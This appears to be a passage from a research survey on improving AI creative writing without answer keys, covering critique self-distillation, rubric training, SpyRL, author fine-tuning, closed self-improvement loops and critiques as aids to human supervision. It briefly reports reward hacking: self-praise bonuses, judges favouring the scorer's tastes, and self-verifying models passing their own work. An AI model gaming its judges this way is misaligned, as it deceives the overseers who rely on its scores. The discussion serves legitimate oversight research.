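Training on other tasks can make writing worse even if the reward has no planted flaw. In the CHERRL experiments, ordinary training on health questions raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 but lowered its WritingBench score from 4.5 to 4.1. When the reward included a bonus for self-praise, the writing score fell to 3.3. Ordinary training on following instructions lowered the writing score only from 4.5 to 4.4, a difference too small to mean much. These results come from one small model, and a model judge gave the WritingBench scores.

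Blind comparisons by readers would be better evidence, but such studies can be very small. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, compared scripts that a model had written with and without a set of learned writing skills, and preferred those written with the skills in 49 of 75 judgments. A professional screenwriter also preferred these scripts to the human originals in 9 of 15 pairs, but random choices would favor them at least that often about 30% of the time.

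That study tested a method. A test for neglect would instead compare successive models from the same company. For example, readers could compare stories by GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 without knowing which model wrote each one. If readers preferred the older model 60% of the time, a test with 200 independent pairs would have about an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level.

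## Methods that have improved open-ended writing

Training against a judge can make writing worse, but since 2025 several groups have improved models' writing without an answer key for its quality. In some of these studies, people preferred the results. Each method uses something else in place of the key, such as a larger model's critiques, a rubric, a vote or a novelist's collected works.

### Turning critiques into better first drafts

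A model that reads a critique can often improve its draft, but users usually want a good answer the first time. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning transferred little of this improvement to first drafts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on story prompts from LitBench, with the much larger Qwen3-235B critiquing each first draft. Rewarding both drafts raised the average score of the second from 5.84 to 8.02 out of 10. The first drafts reached only 6.41, lower than the 6.83 the model reached when trained on scores without critiques.

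Their self-distillation method trains the first draft directly:

1. The actor answers a request, and the larger model criticises the answer.
2. The actor reads the request, its answer and the critique, and writes a second answer.
3. A verifier or judge scores both answers.
4. Training treats the second answer as a reply to the request alone. It makes that answer more probable if its reward beats the average for first answers, and less probable if it falls short.

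Comparing second answers with first answers lets the actor keep learning even when all its second answers are correct. GRPO normally compares answers of the same kind, so the actor would learn nothing from such a group. With eight second answers per question and a 95% chance that each is correct, this would happen for about two-thirds of the questions. If the second answers are compared with first answers instead, and a quarter of the first answers are correct, each correct second answer scores 0.75 above the first answers' average. The actor then continues to learn until its first answers are just as good.

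The method leaves some bias uncorrected. The actor wrote its second answers after reading a critique, so they are a skewed sample of what it would write without one. The standard correction multiplies each answer's influence by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. For whole answers to competition problems, the logarithm of this ratio averaged 142, so a handful of answers could have outweighed all the others. Song and colleagues got better results without the correction.

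Their other method, feedback modelling, has the actor predict the critique of its own answer while it learns from rewards:

objective = expected reward + λ · log P(critique | request, answer)

λ sets the weight of the prediction exercise, which resembles critique fine-tuning. It should help most when success is rare. If one attempt in 1,000 earns a reward, the actor needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to learn reliably which way to change, but every failed attempt comes with a critique. Song and colleagues prove this only for a simplified model of early training.

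The table shows scores for first answers, which the models wrote without a critique. The column for better instructions shows scores for Feedback Descent, a method that rewrote the prompt without changing the model's parameters.

| Test | Untrained | Training on scores only | Better instructions | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles solved | 5.8% | 37.3% | 5.5% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
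| MATH500 problems solved | 37.6% | 55.8% | 42.4% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.25 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 5.30 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

In the logic puzzles, the model has to work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Feedback modelling raised its solve rate by 82 percentage points, and self-distillation raised the LitBench score by 4.6 points. These gains are measured in different units, so they can't be compared directly. A judge might also give an 8 or 9 to nearly every story that avoids some obvious fault.

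The LitBench score also seems to have been easy to raise. Five rounds of changes to the prompt, based on 20 training examples, raised it 88% as much as self-distillation did, but did not improve performance on the logic puzzles. Evidently, the untrained model could write stories that the judge scored well when given the right instructions.

A language model scored the LitBench stories. It may have been the same model that wrote the critiques, since Song and colleagues also call the feedback provider a judge. If so, the actor learned from critiques that reflected the scorer's preferences, and part of the gain could be a closer fit to those preferences. Song and colleagues also trained the actor without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which leaves more room for reward hacking.

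WritingBench is a better test, because GPT-4.1-mini gave the scores and many of the tasks don't involve stories. Self-distillation gained 1.0 points there. Reinforcement learning on both drafts gained 0.58 with the same kind of critiques, so the difference came from how self-distillation used them. In logic and mathematics, self-distillation worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with only a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. That comparison doesn't show how much the content of the critiques helped the stories.

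### Learning to revise before answering

Reasoning before answering helps much less in writing than in mathematics. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning raised its score from 20.9% to 67.3% on the mathematics competition AIME 2025, but only from 71.2 to 71.8 out of 100 on WritingBench. The models they studied often checked their work and went back to correct it when doing mathematics, but mostly planned when writing.

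Liu and colleagues built training examples in which a model revises as it reasons. A writer model produced a draft, and a judge model scored it against a rubric and commented on it. The writer then restated the comments as its own reasoning, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and revised the draft. The researchers repeated this for up to three rounds and kept only revisions that scored higher than the previous version. After fine-tuning on 3,000 of these examples, Qwen3-8B could criticise and correct a draft before the user saw anything.

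They continued with reinforcement learning on 5,000 other requests. The answer earned 1 if a judge preferred it to a good reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each self-criticism in the reasoning earned +1 if it identified a real problem, proposed a change that fitted the rubric, and led to that change in the final text. Otherwise it earned −1. Like TAIScore, this ties the reward to what the critique changed. For answers that won or tied, the total was

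reward = 0.25 × answer reward + 0.75 × average reward for self-criticism

A losing answer earned 0. Oddly, the formula gives a lower reward, −0.5, to an answer that beats the reference if all its self-criticisms are faulty.

The WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8. Several comparisons help to explain the gain:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 71.84 |
| Fine-tuning on the final revised texts only | 76.70 |
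| Fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning and answers | 78.82 |
| Fine-tuning on the full records of revision | 80.71 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on answers | 82.22 |
| The same, with rewards for self-criticism as well | 83.80 |

Much of the improvement came from imitating good examples, but training on the records of revision added 4 points over training on the final texts alone. Rewarding self-criticism added 1.6 points and shortened the reasoning by about 20%.

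Liu and colleagues designed the method assuming that writing has some checkable faults, such as repetition, factual errors and ignored instructions, which a model can find and correct. When DeepSeek-V3.1 sorted the helpful revisions on WritingBench into types, only 30% corrected facts or logic, or met a requirement the draft had missed. The other 70% improved qualities such as clarity, coherence and depth. If that classification is right, most of what the model learned goes beyond fixing checkable faults.

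A critic model supplied with WritingBench gave the scores. Three model judges evaluated 100 texts using rubrics, and human experts who reviewed those evaluations agreed with about 90% of them. The experts saw each judge's score and reasons before deciding whether they agreed, and it is easier to accept a plausible verdict than to reach the same one independently. Their agreement also doesn't show whether readers would prefer the trained model's writing.

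### Giving the writer the rubric

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) gives the writing model the criteria before it starts writing. For each request, Qwen3-32B proposes 15 to 20 qualities that the text should have, merges them into five to eight, and describes what a text would look like at each level of each quality. For the quality of an argument, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion and whether the text explains the connection.

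The same model then wrote five responses to each of 15,000 requests, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on the response that scored highest under the rubric. They used about 4,000 other requests for reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B's scores as the reward. A small model called RubricGen-4B produces a rubric for each new request, so users don't have to write one.

On WritingBench, scored here from 0 to 1 by the critic model, the 4-billion-parameter writer improved from 0.681 to 0.863 overall and from 0.64 to 0.84 on the literature and art tasks. How the rubrics were made mattered. Fine-tuning gave an overall score of 0.725 without rubrics, 0.719 with rubrics that Qwen3-32B had written in a single step, and 0.816 with rubrics from the longer procedure. Reinforcement learning then added 0.047 with either kind of rubric.

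WritingBench may overstate this method's benefit, because it also scores each text by criteria written for the particular request. A writer that has read a good guess at those criteria has already seen most of what it will be scored on. This advantage is legitimate to the extent that the criteria describe good writing.

Four experts also scored anonymous responses. The average score they gave rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for a model twice as large. These gains were almost as large as those in the critic model's scores, so the improvement is not just an artifact of one automated scorer. But the experts used the same written criteria and scale as the model judges, and the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a model can improve on a rubric and still do worse when judges compare whole answers.

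### Changing the criteria during training

Motwani and colleagues achieved their 70.5% preference rate among human annotators with Rubric Curriculum RL. The model writes eight stories for a prompt without being given the criteria, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats.

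The first criterion is whether the story does what the prompt asks. Plot and character come next, and originality comes last. The newest criterion has half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. If a story beats five of the seven others on the newest criterion and three of the seven on each earlier one, its score is 0.5 × 5/7 + 0.5 × 3/7, or about 0.57.

Comparing stories on one criterion at a time gives a clearer signal than asking for an overall verdict, where differences in plot, dialogue and everything else can hide a difference in originality. Motwani and colleagues show that, when the comparison is close, an overall verdict carries roughly α² times as much information about a criterion as a separate comparison does, where α is the criterion's share of the overall weight. With 13 equally weighted criteria, that is 1/169 as much. Separate comparisons are more work for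 the judge. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so with 13 criteria each prompt needs 364 comparisons by the end of training.

The researchers also tested the two main ideas separately. The table shows the gain on HealthBench and how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's on FictionBench, a set of story prompts.

| Reward | Stories preferred | HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|
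| Absolute scores, all criteria from the start | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| Absolute scores, criteria added over time | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| Comparisons in pairs, all criteria from the start | 69.6% | – |
| Comparisons in pairs, criteria added over time | 73.9% | +14.6% |

For stories, most of the improvement came from comparing them in pairs. The order of the criteria didn't seem to matter, since three random orders produced results between 73.9% and 81.0%. For health questions, most of the improvement came from adding criteria over time, and comparisons in pairs contributed little. Motwani and colleagues explain that many medical criteria, such as whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects, are easy to check, so absolute scores are already fairly reliable. It is easier to judge which of two stories is more vivid than to rate one story's vividness on a scale of ten.

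All three annotators agreed on 71% of the story pairs, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was a moderate 0.55. The annotators preferred the trained model less often for coherence (61.5%) than overall. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model still lost most of its FictionBench comparisons with an untrained model twice its size, though its win rate rose from 12% to 40%.

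The researchers published a pair of stories that shows flaws the numbers may not reflect. The prompt asked for a story about a diplomat whose cloak attracts curious looks on a distant colony. The trained model gave the colonists bioluminescent tattoos and the diplomat a name, but left out the cloak. The base model's story had neither the tattoos nor the name, but a stallholder did remark on the diplomat's clothes. Both stories rely on grand contrasts, such as "Understanding is not a bridge. It is a mirror" in the trained model's story.

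Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient as the writer trains. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that when one model both produces and verifies answers during training, it tends to pass too many of its own, which inflates the reward unless researchers take steps to stabilise it.

### Anchoring the critic to facts

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a method from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, that updates the critic during training but uses checkable tasks to keep it accurate. On open-ended requests, the model compares its own responses in pairs under several rubrics. Some rubrics describe general qualities such as clarity, and others are meant to block known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good. The critic also keeps training on tasks with verifiable answers, which the team hopes will improve its judgment on subjective tasks.

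That hope is plausible but hard to test from the finished model. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, Kimi K2 had the best WritingBench score of any general-purpose model, at 0.859. But it is far larger than the models in the other experiments described here, so we can't tell from the score how much the self-critique contributed. Experience with mathematics could make a critic better at spotting contradictions in a story without making it better at judging dialogue. The Kimi Team also warns that the rubrics may favor confident answers even where a question is ambiguous.

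Another approach is to check the critique instead of the whole text. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a critic to identify an output's most likely flaw, such as a factual error or a case that a program doesn't handle. An external validator checks only for that flaw. The critic is rewarded if the flaw is real, and the generator is rewarded if it isn't, so training pushes both to improve. This method avoids checking every possible criterion, and it improved the factual accuracy of generated text and the correctness of code.

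In fiction, a validator could confirm a continuity error, but checking a claim that the ending is unearned would still require something like a panel of readers. RLAC therefore allows more of a text to be checked, but it does not solve the problem of how to judge matters of taste.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, go further and rebuild the writing task around a fact that a program can check. Their method, SpyRL, is based on a party game called *Who Is the Spy?* Five copies of a model receive a story prompt, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with a continuous 20% of the text hidden. Each copy writes a story, reads the others' stories, and votes on who the spy is.

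Voters earn 1 for identifying the spy and 0 otherwise, which a program can check. The writers' rewards depend on the votes. With the method's two adjustable weights set to 1, they are

spy's reward = −(s − c)

other writer's reward = (s − c)/4 − (v − c)

Here s is the number of votes for the spy, v is the number for the writer being scored, and c is the average for the four writers who aren't the spy. Suppose the spy gets three votes and one innocent writer gets two. Then c is 0.5, the spy earns −2.5, the innocent writer with two votes earns −0.875, and the other three earn 1.125 each. The rewards always add up to zero, so one writer can gain only if another loses.

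The hidden fact makes the voters' reward checkable but not the writers'. Suppose a prompt is about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter from his dead wife, and the spy's version leaves out the letter. The spy might write about a keeper who finds an injured seal. Voters could easily detect that story, but it could also be the best of the five. The votes relate to quality largely because players are instructed to look for the weakest output by criteria suited to the task. In 100 test games, GPT-4o tended to give lower ranks to stories that attracted more votes, so the connection held at least roughly.

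Ten PhD students ranked anonymous responses to 400 prompts, with one reader per prompt. They preferred SpyRL's responses to those of the untrained Qwen3-4B for 80% of the prompts from r/WritingPrompts and 85% of those from WritingBench. On the Reddit prompts, they preferred SpyRL more often for emotion (82.5%) than for consistency (64.5%). SpyRL also came close to a model trained with GPT-4o as a rubric judge, winning 48% to 49% of their comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, which probably favored the model trained with it.

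Wang and colleagues also found signs of the neglect problem. In their experiment, using the game to train a model on mathematics made its creative writing worse, and GPT-4o preferred it to the untrained model's only 41% of the time. Training on summaries, another kind of writing, improved the model's creative writing, which won 59% of the time in the same comparison.

### Learning from published prose

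All these methods start from text that a model wrote, so they can only select from what it already tends to write. Developers can avoid this limit by fine-tuning the model to imitate good human prose directly, which needs no judge or critic. Li and colleagues instead used published writing to correct their rubrics.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages by writers with postgraduate training to passages by several leading models. Each passage was up to 450 words long and imitated one of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and lower values mean readers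 preferred the human writing.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, and the experts' preference reversed in favor of the AI passages. The odds ratio rose to 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. AI detectors flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, compared with 97% of the prompted ones. Statistical analysis linked the reversal to the loss of features typical of AI writing, such as a high density of clichés.

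This is a harder test than beating an untrained copy of the same model, because the opponents were skilled people. It is also narrow, because a 450-word passage doesn't have to sustain a plot and the task was to imitate an existing voice instead of developing a new one. The method also requires a large body of work by a good writer, so it can't easily train a model to write better than the best human writers.

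### What people have confirmed

The table sets the methods side by side. All the WritingBench results come from models, but the studies used different scales.

| Method | What replaced the answer key | What improved | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation (Song and colleagues) | A larger model's critiques and a judge's scores | LitBench, 4.20 to 8.80; WritingBench, 5.71 to 6.71 | Models |
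| Feedback modelling (Song and colleagues) | The same | LitBench, 4.20 to 8.40; WritingBench, 5.71 to 6.39 | Models |
| R2-Write (Liu and colleagues) | A judge's critiques and its comparisons with a reference text | WritingBench, 71.8 to 83.8 | Models |
| Writer-R1, smaller model (Zhao and colleagues) | Rubrics for each request and a model's scores | WritingBench, 0.681 to 0.863; expert scores, 0.546 to 0.708 | Models and four experts |
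| Rubric Curriculum RL (Motwani and colleagues) | Choices between stories by a frozen copy of the model | Preferred to the base model 70.5% of the time | Three annotators; models in other tests |
| SpyRL (Wang and colleagues) | Votes on who had an incomplete prompt | Preferred to the base model 80% and 85% of the time | Ten PhD students; GPT-4o in other tests |
| Self-critique (Kimi Team) | The model's own comparisons, anchored to checkable tasks | Effect on writing not known separately | – |
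| RLAC (Wu, Zhang and colleagues) | An outside check of one suspected flaw | Factual accuracy and code, not fiction | External validators |
| Author fine-tuning (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon) | An author's complete works | Experts preferred it to trained human writers | Expert and other readers |

The preference rates don't show that SpyRL is better than Rubric Curriculum RL. Both studies started from Qwen3-4B, but they used different prompts and readers, and nobody compared the two trained models directly.

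The two studies in the table that trained writers on written critiques, by Song and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, used models to judge the writing. The methods that people evaluated used rubrics, comparisons, votes or published books instead. The best human evidence on critiques in recent work on writing is a small comparison by three students in the TAIScore study. The human results therefore show that training can improve writing without an answer key, but they provide less evidence about whether critiques are a good substitute for one. Readers could test this directly in a blind comparison of first drafts from self-distillation and first drafts from training on scores alone.

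## What follows for self-improvement beyond checkable tasks

A model that can improve its stories without an answer key could keep criticising its own work and training on the results, but how far it improves depends on what enters the process from outside.

In a *closed loop*, one model writes, criticises and judges, and training uses only that model's output. In a *fed loop*, the model also receives outside information during training, such as human edits, readers' choices, expert texts or later outcomes. Most real systems fall between the two. Motwani and colleagues, for instance, used a frozen copy of the writing model as the judge but supplied the criteria themselves.

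### What a closed loop can gain

A closed loop can bring a model's writing up to the level of its judgment. A model may recognise a predictable ending but still write one, and training on the stories it accepts should make such endings rarer. However, the model can't learn anything about readers this way that its parameters don't already reflect. The data-processing inequality from information theory expresses this limit. Let T be readers' tastes, θ₀ the model's parameters before training and θ₁ its parameters afterwards. If training uses only what the model itself produces, then

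I(T; θ₁) ≤ I(T; θ₀)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The stories can still improve, because knowledge in the parameters may have had little influence on the model's drafts.

Suppose a magazine's readers prefer the present tense 60% of the time, and nothing in the model's parameters reflects this. The model could not discover the preference by criticizing its own work, however much it did so. But if readers made about 70 independent choices between stories that differ only in tense, there would be a 95% chance that most of the choices favored the present tense.

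A closed loop should therefore stall once the model can't tell its better drafts from its worse ones. The models in the study by Song, Zhang and colleagues soon came close to this point on mathematics. A loop can also stall earlier if the model finds a fault but fails to fix it.

This seems to have happened in the experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had also sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper itself, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing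 their claims and adding caveats, but did not rethink their data or methods. When the most lenient of several outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, the agents gave its verdict too much weight.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so the AI reviewer's constant rejections don't show that it could tell good research from bad.

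### What outside information adds

Each kind of outside information has a different limit:

| Source | What it can add | Where it should stall |
|---|---|---|
| Human edits | The change an editor would make to a particular passage | Skilled editors are scarce, and their edits usually stay close to the draft |
| Readers' choices | What a particular audience enjoys | A reward model trained on old choices becomes less reliable as the actor's style changes |
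| Expert texts | Writing outside the model's usual range | Imitation offers no clear way past the best of the texts |
| Later outcomes | Whether a plan or prediction worked | Outcomes can take years and have other causes |

Expert texts can help teach a model to plan as well as to write. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) starts from answers already known to be good and works backwards to a plausible line of thought behind each one, which a model can then learn from. The finished text comes from outside the model, but the reasoning is reconstructed and may be quite different from the author's own.

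*Writing-Zero* (2025) is closer to a closed loop. Its judge compares two pieces of creative writing and criticises them using principles it generates itself. The study reports stable training, but its training curves show a reward model's scores, which can't establish whether readers would notice an improvement.

Li and colleagues ran much the same loop with different amounts of outside help. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, had to create a set of ten valid research tasks that AI agents would find difficult. It also attempted the tasks, graded the answers and criticised the set, then revised it over ten rounds. Lower agent scores meant a harder set. Without human direction, Muse Spark scored 90 out of 100 on its best set, and Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the loop, scored 98.

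In another version, people gave the model a one-sentence instruction to test whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's objection, and the scores were 84 and 83. With detailed instructions and a curated collection of sources, they fell to 44 and 66. Detailed help did less harm on tasks about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, where it lowered Claude's score from 91 to 84.

The model's own critiques were useful for finding faults that are easy to confirm, such as files that leaked the answers and a supposed book chapter whose saved copy was really a website's home page. People contributed more by deciding what was worth testing and how to test it. However, the comparison relies on a single run without human direction, and the model also chose the subject in that run, so the difference may partly reflect an easier subject.

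### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

If training on mathematics and code also made models better writers, developers wouldn't need to use readers' choices in the self-improvement loop. To test this, they could train a model only on checkable tasks and have readers compare stories it wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The model should already follow instructions well before this training, because otherwise readers might prefer the later stories only for following the prompt better.

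Skill carries over between similar checkable tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training on 1,700 coding tasks improved a model's results on six other benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The behaviors that changed were ones that the training tasks and reward favored, so there is little reason to expect the same training to improve the model's stories.

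Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested a larger jump, from mathematics to conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no previous training as an assistant, on 5,000 prompts each. They varied the prompts and the source of the reward but not the training algorithm. The first two columns of results show the percentage of problems solved, and the last two show how often a judge model preferred the answers to those of a reference model.

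| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with a verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier improved AlpacaEval scores 45% as much as training on conversation did, and Arena-Hard scores 71% as much. More checkable data may not close this gap. An existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

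Transfer in the other direction was almost complete. The model trained on conversation did about as well on MATH500 and HumanEval as the one trained on mathematics, even though it never saw a reference answer. This counts against the view that developers have to start from checkable tasks. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may itself have learned to recognise correct reasoning, so the result doesn't show that learning conversational style improves mathematical reasoning.

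The conversation scores also do not show that training on mathematics improves fiction. The benchmarks consist of general requests, and a language model judged the answers. Some of the gain may come from a raw model learning to give organised, relevant answers. The model must have learned more than the format of a conversation, because imitating 5,000 sample conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score to 2.6.

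A model can follow instructions better without writing better fiction. A request for a 200-word lighthouse story without dialogue sets three requirements, and a dull story can meet them all. Readers will notice if a model ignores them, but when two stories both comply, readers can prefer one only for qualities the request didn't specify. The higher MT-Bench score after critique fine-tuning is therefore ambiguous, since it could reflect either kind of improvement. There is more direct evidence against improvement in fiction. When Wang, Shi and colleagues used their spy game for mathematics, the model's stories got worse in GPT-4o's judgment.

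In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that skill at checkable tasks explains why models write well. They think a better explanation is training on similar tasks, with human feedback or a model's self-critique. They don't test this, but it fits the results of Yin and colleagues, in which conversation improved most when the model trained on conversation.

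### Slow checks and missing checks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria. They distinguish this from whether people judge the task reliably, and count writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise. That is reasonable for a short scene, which a reader can finish and react to in a minute. They are more concerned about tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong. For these tasks, it matters a great deal whether later events will expose the mistake.

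Research judgment often has a slow check, because experiments eventually produce results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used such results to score how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding model, the same in every run, carries them out. Each run gets up to 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

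compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

The multiplier is the time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. That score is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach it and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

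The results showed whose choices of experiment worked better, so nobody had to define good taste in experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have quick, clear results, and they didn't test whether models can choose problems worth studying. They also found a weakness in how models interpret results. In the best human runs, people measured how much scores varied between repeated experiments and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions they classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component new to the research literature, so the test provides little evidence about who is better at inventing ideas.

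Some results of policy advice usually take years to check, and others can't be checked at all. Suppose a model advises a city to charge drivers for entering the centre. Traffic counts will show within a couple of years whether congestion fell, although changes in fuel prices may be part of the reason. They won't show whether the charge was fair to people who can barely afford it. Developers could train on the traffic counts, but if each outcome takes two years, a decade allows only five rounds of training. They could collect thousands of outcomes in each round, but one recession might distort most of them.

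People may have to rely on conceptual work before anyone can check it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they see whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they can use experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith counts relativity as normal science, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

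Carlsmith applies this to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats, but they can't yet test whether a safety strategy would work on a system far more capable than today's. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about automating the empirical work, and suggests using it to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. Rashkin and colleagues did something similar with stories, and the same caution applies, because natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

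A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *can we safely automate alignment research* objects that conceptual work is also "load-bearing" in normal science. The commenter had looked up how quickly the body reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. Somebody has to work out what each experiment measured before anyone can draw conclusions from the numbers. If the objection is right, poor conceptual judgment could still hold back a model that excels at running experiments, even in fields with plenty of data.

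### Whether the gap is growing

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They cite the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-wrote, as first evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended research. The study is good evidence that agents failed at two demanding projects, although the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. It can't show that the gap is growing, which would require results on both kinds of task from at least two points in time.

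One of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments compares an older model with a newer one. For four tasks, they withheld the scoring method and the data that models normally use to check their progress, and told the models only that a hidden score existed.

| Compute multiplier | Scoring visible | Scoring hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Newer model's advantage | 8.0 times | 9.5 times |

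If models were improving mainly where they can see a score, the newer model's advantage should have shrunk when the score was hidden. It didn't, so the experiment provides no sign of a widening gap. With only four tasks, the margins of error are wide, and even the drop in each model's multiplier isn't statistically significant. The submissions also had a correct ranking even when the score was hidden, and there may be no such ranking for stories or safety strategies.

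Without a score to consult, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, which in effect gave it feedback it could use to improve. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and these tests often predicted the final score poorly.

### Critiques as help for human supervisors

Saunders and colleagues proposed using critiques to help people supervise work that is too difficult for them to evaluate alone. If critiques were useful only for checkable tasks, where a verifier would already catch many errors, they would not help with the work people most need help evaluating.

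But a person can weigh a critique without a verifier if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, as it was for the people who checked summaries with a model's help. The research papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this can also work for expert material. One human grader objected that the main personality traits in a paper on AI personas looked hand-picked, and the agent's final self-review contained the same objection. The AI reviews raised many of the experts' criticisms but mixed the most damaging ones with minor complaints. An expert given such a list could probably have picked out the decisive objection, while someone new to the field might have treated all the criticisms alike, as the agents did.

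There must be a limit to how far critiques can extend a person's judgment. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they divided it into small questions and listened to AI systems debate them. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions will themselves require judgment. They warn that if developers train AI researchers on human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers tend to miss. Rewarding a critic for convincing people could have the same effect.

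Critics may also miss errors that aren't in any single piece of work. Suppose that ten studies each conclude that a new AI system is safe, and that each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false in a way that undermines every study, that chance is at least 5%. A critic that reads the studies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of current proposals for supervising AI research, because those proposals have no good way to combine related judgments.

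Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how much critiques help by using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts could evaluate the same work with and without a model's critiques, and researchers could compare their verdicts with the experts'. The test would have to include plenty of sound work, to show whether the critiques also lead non-experts to reject sound work they would otherwise accept.
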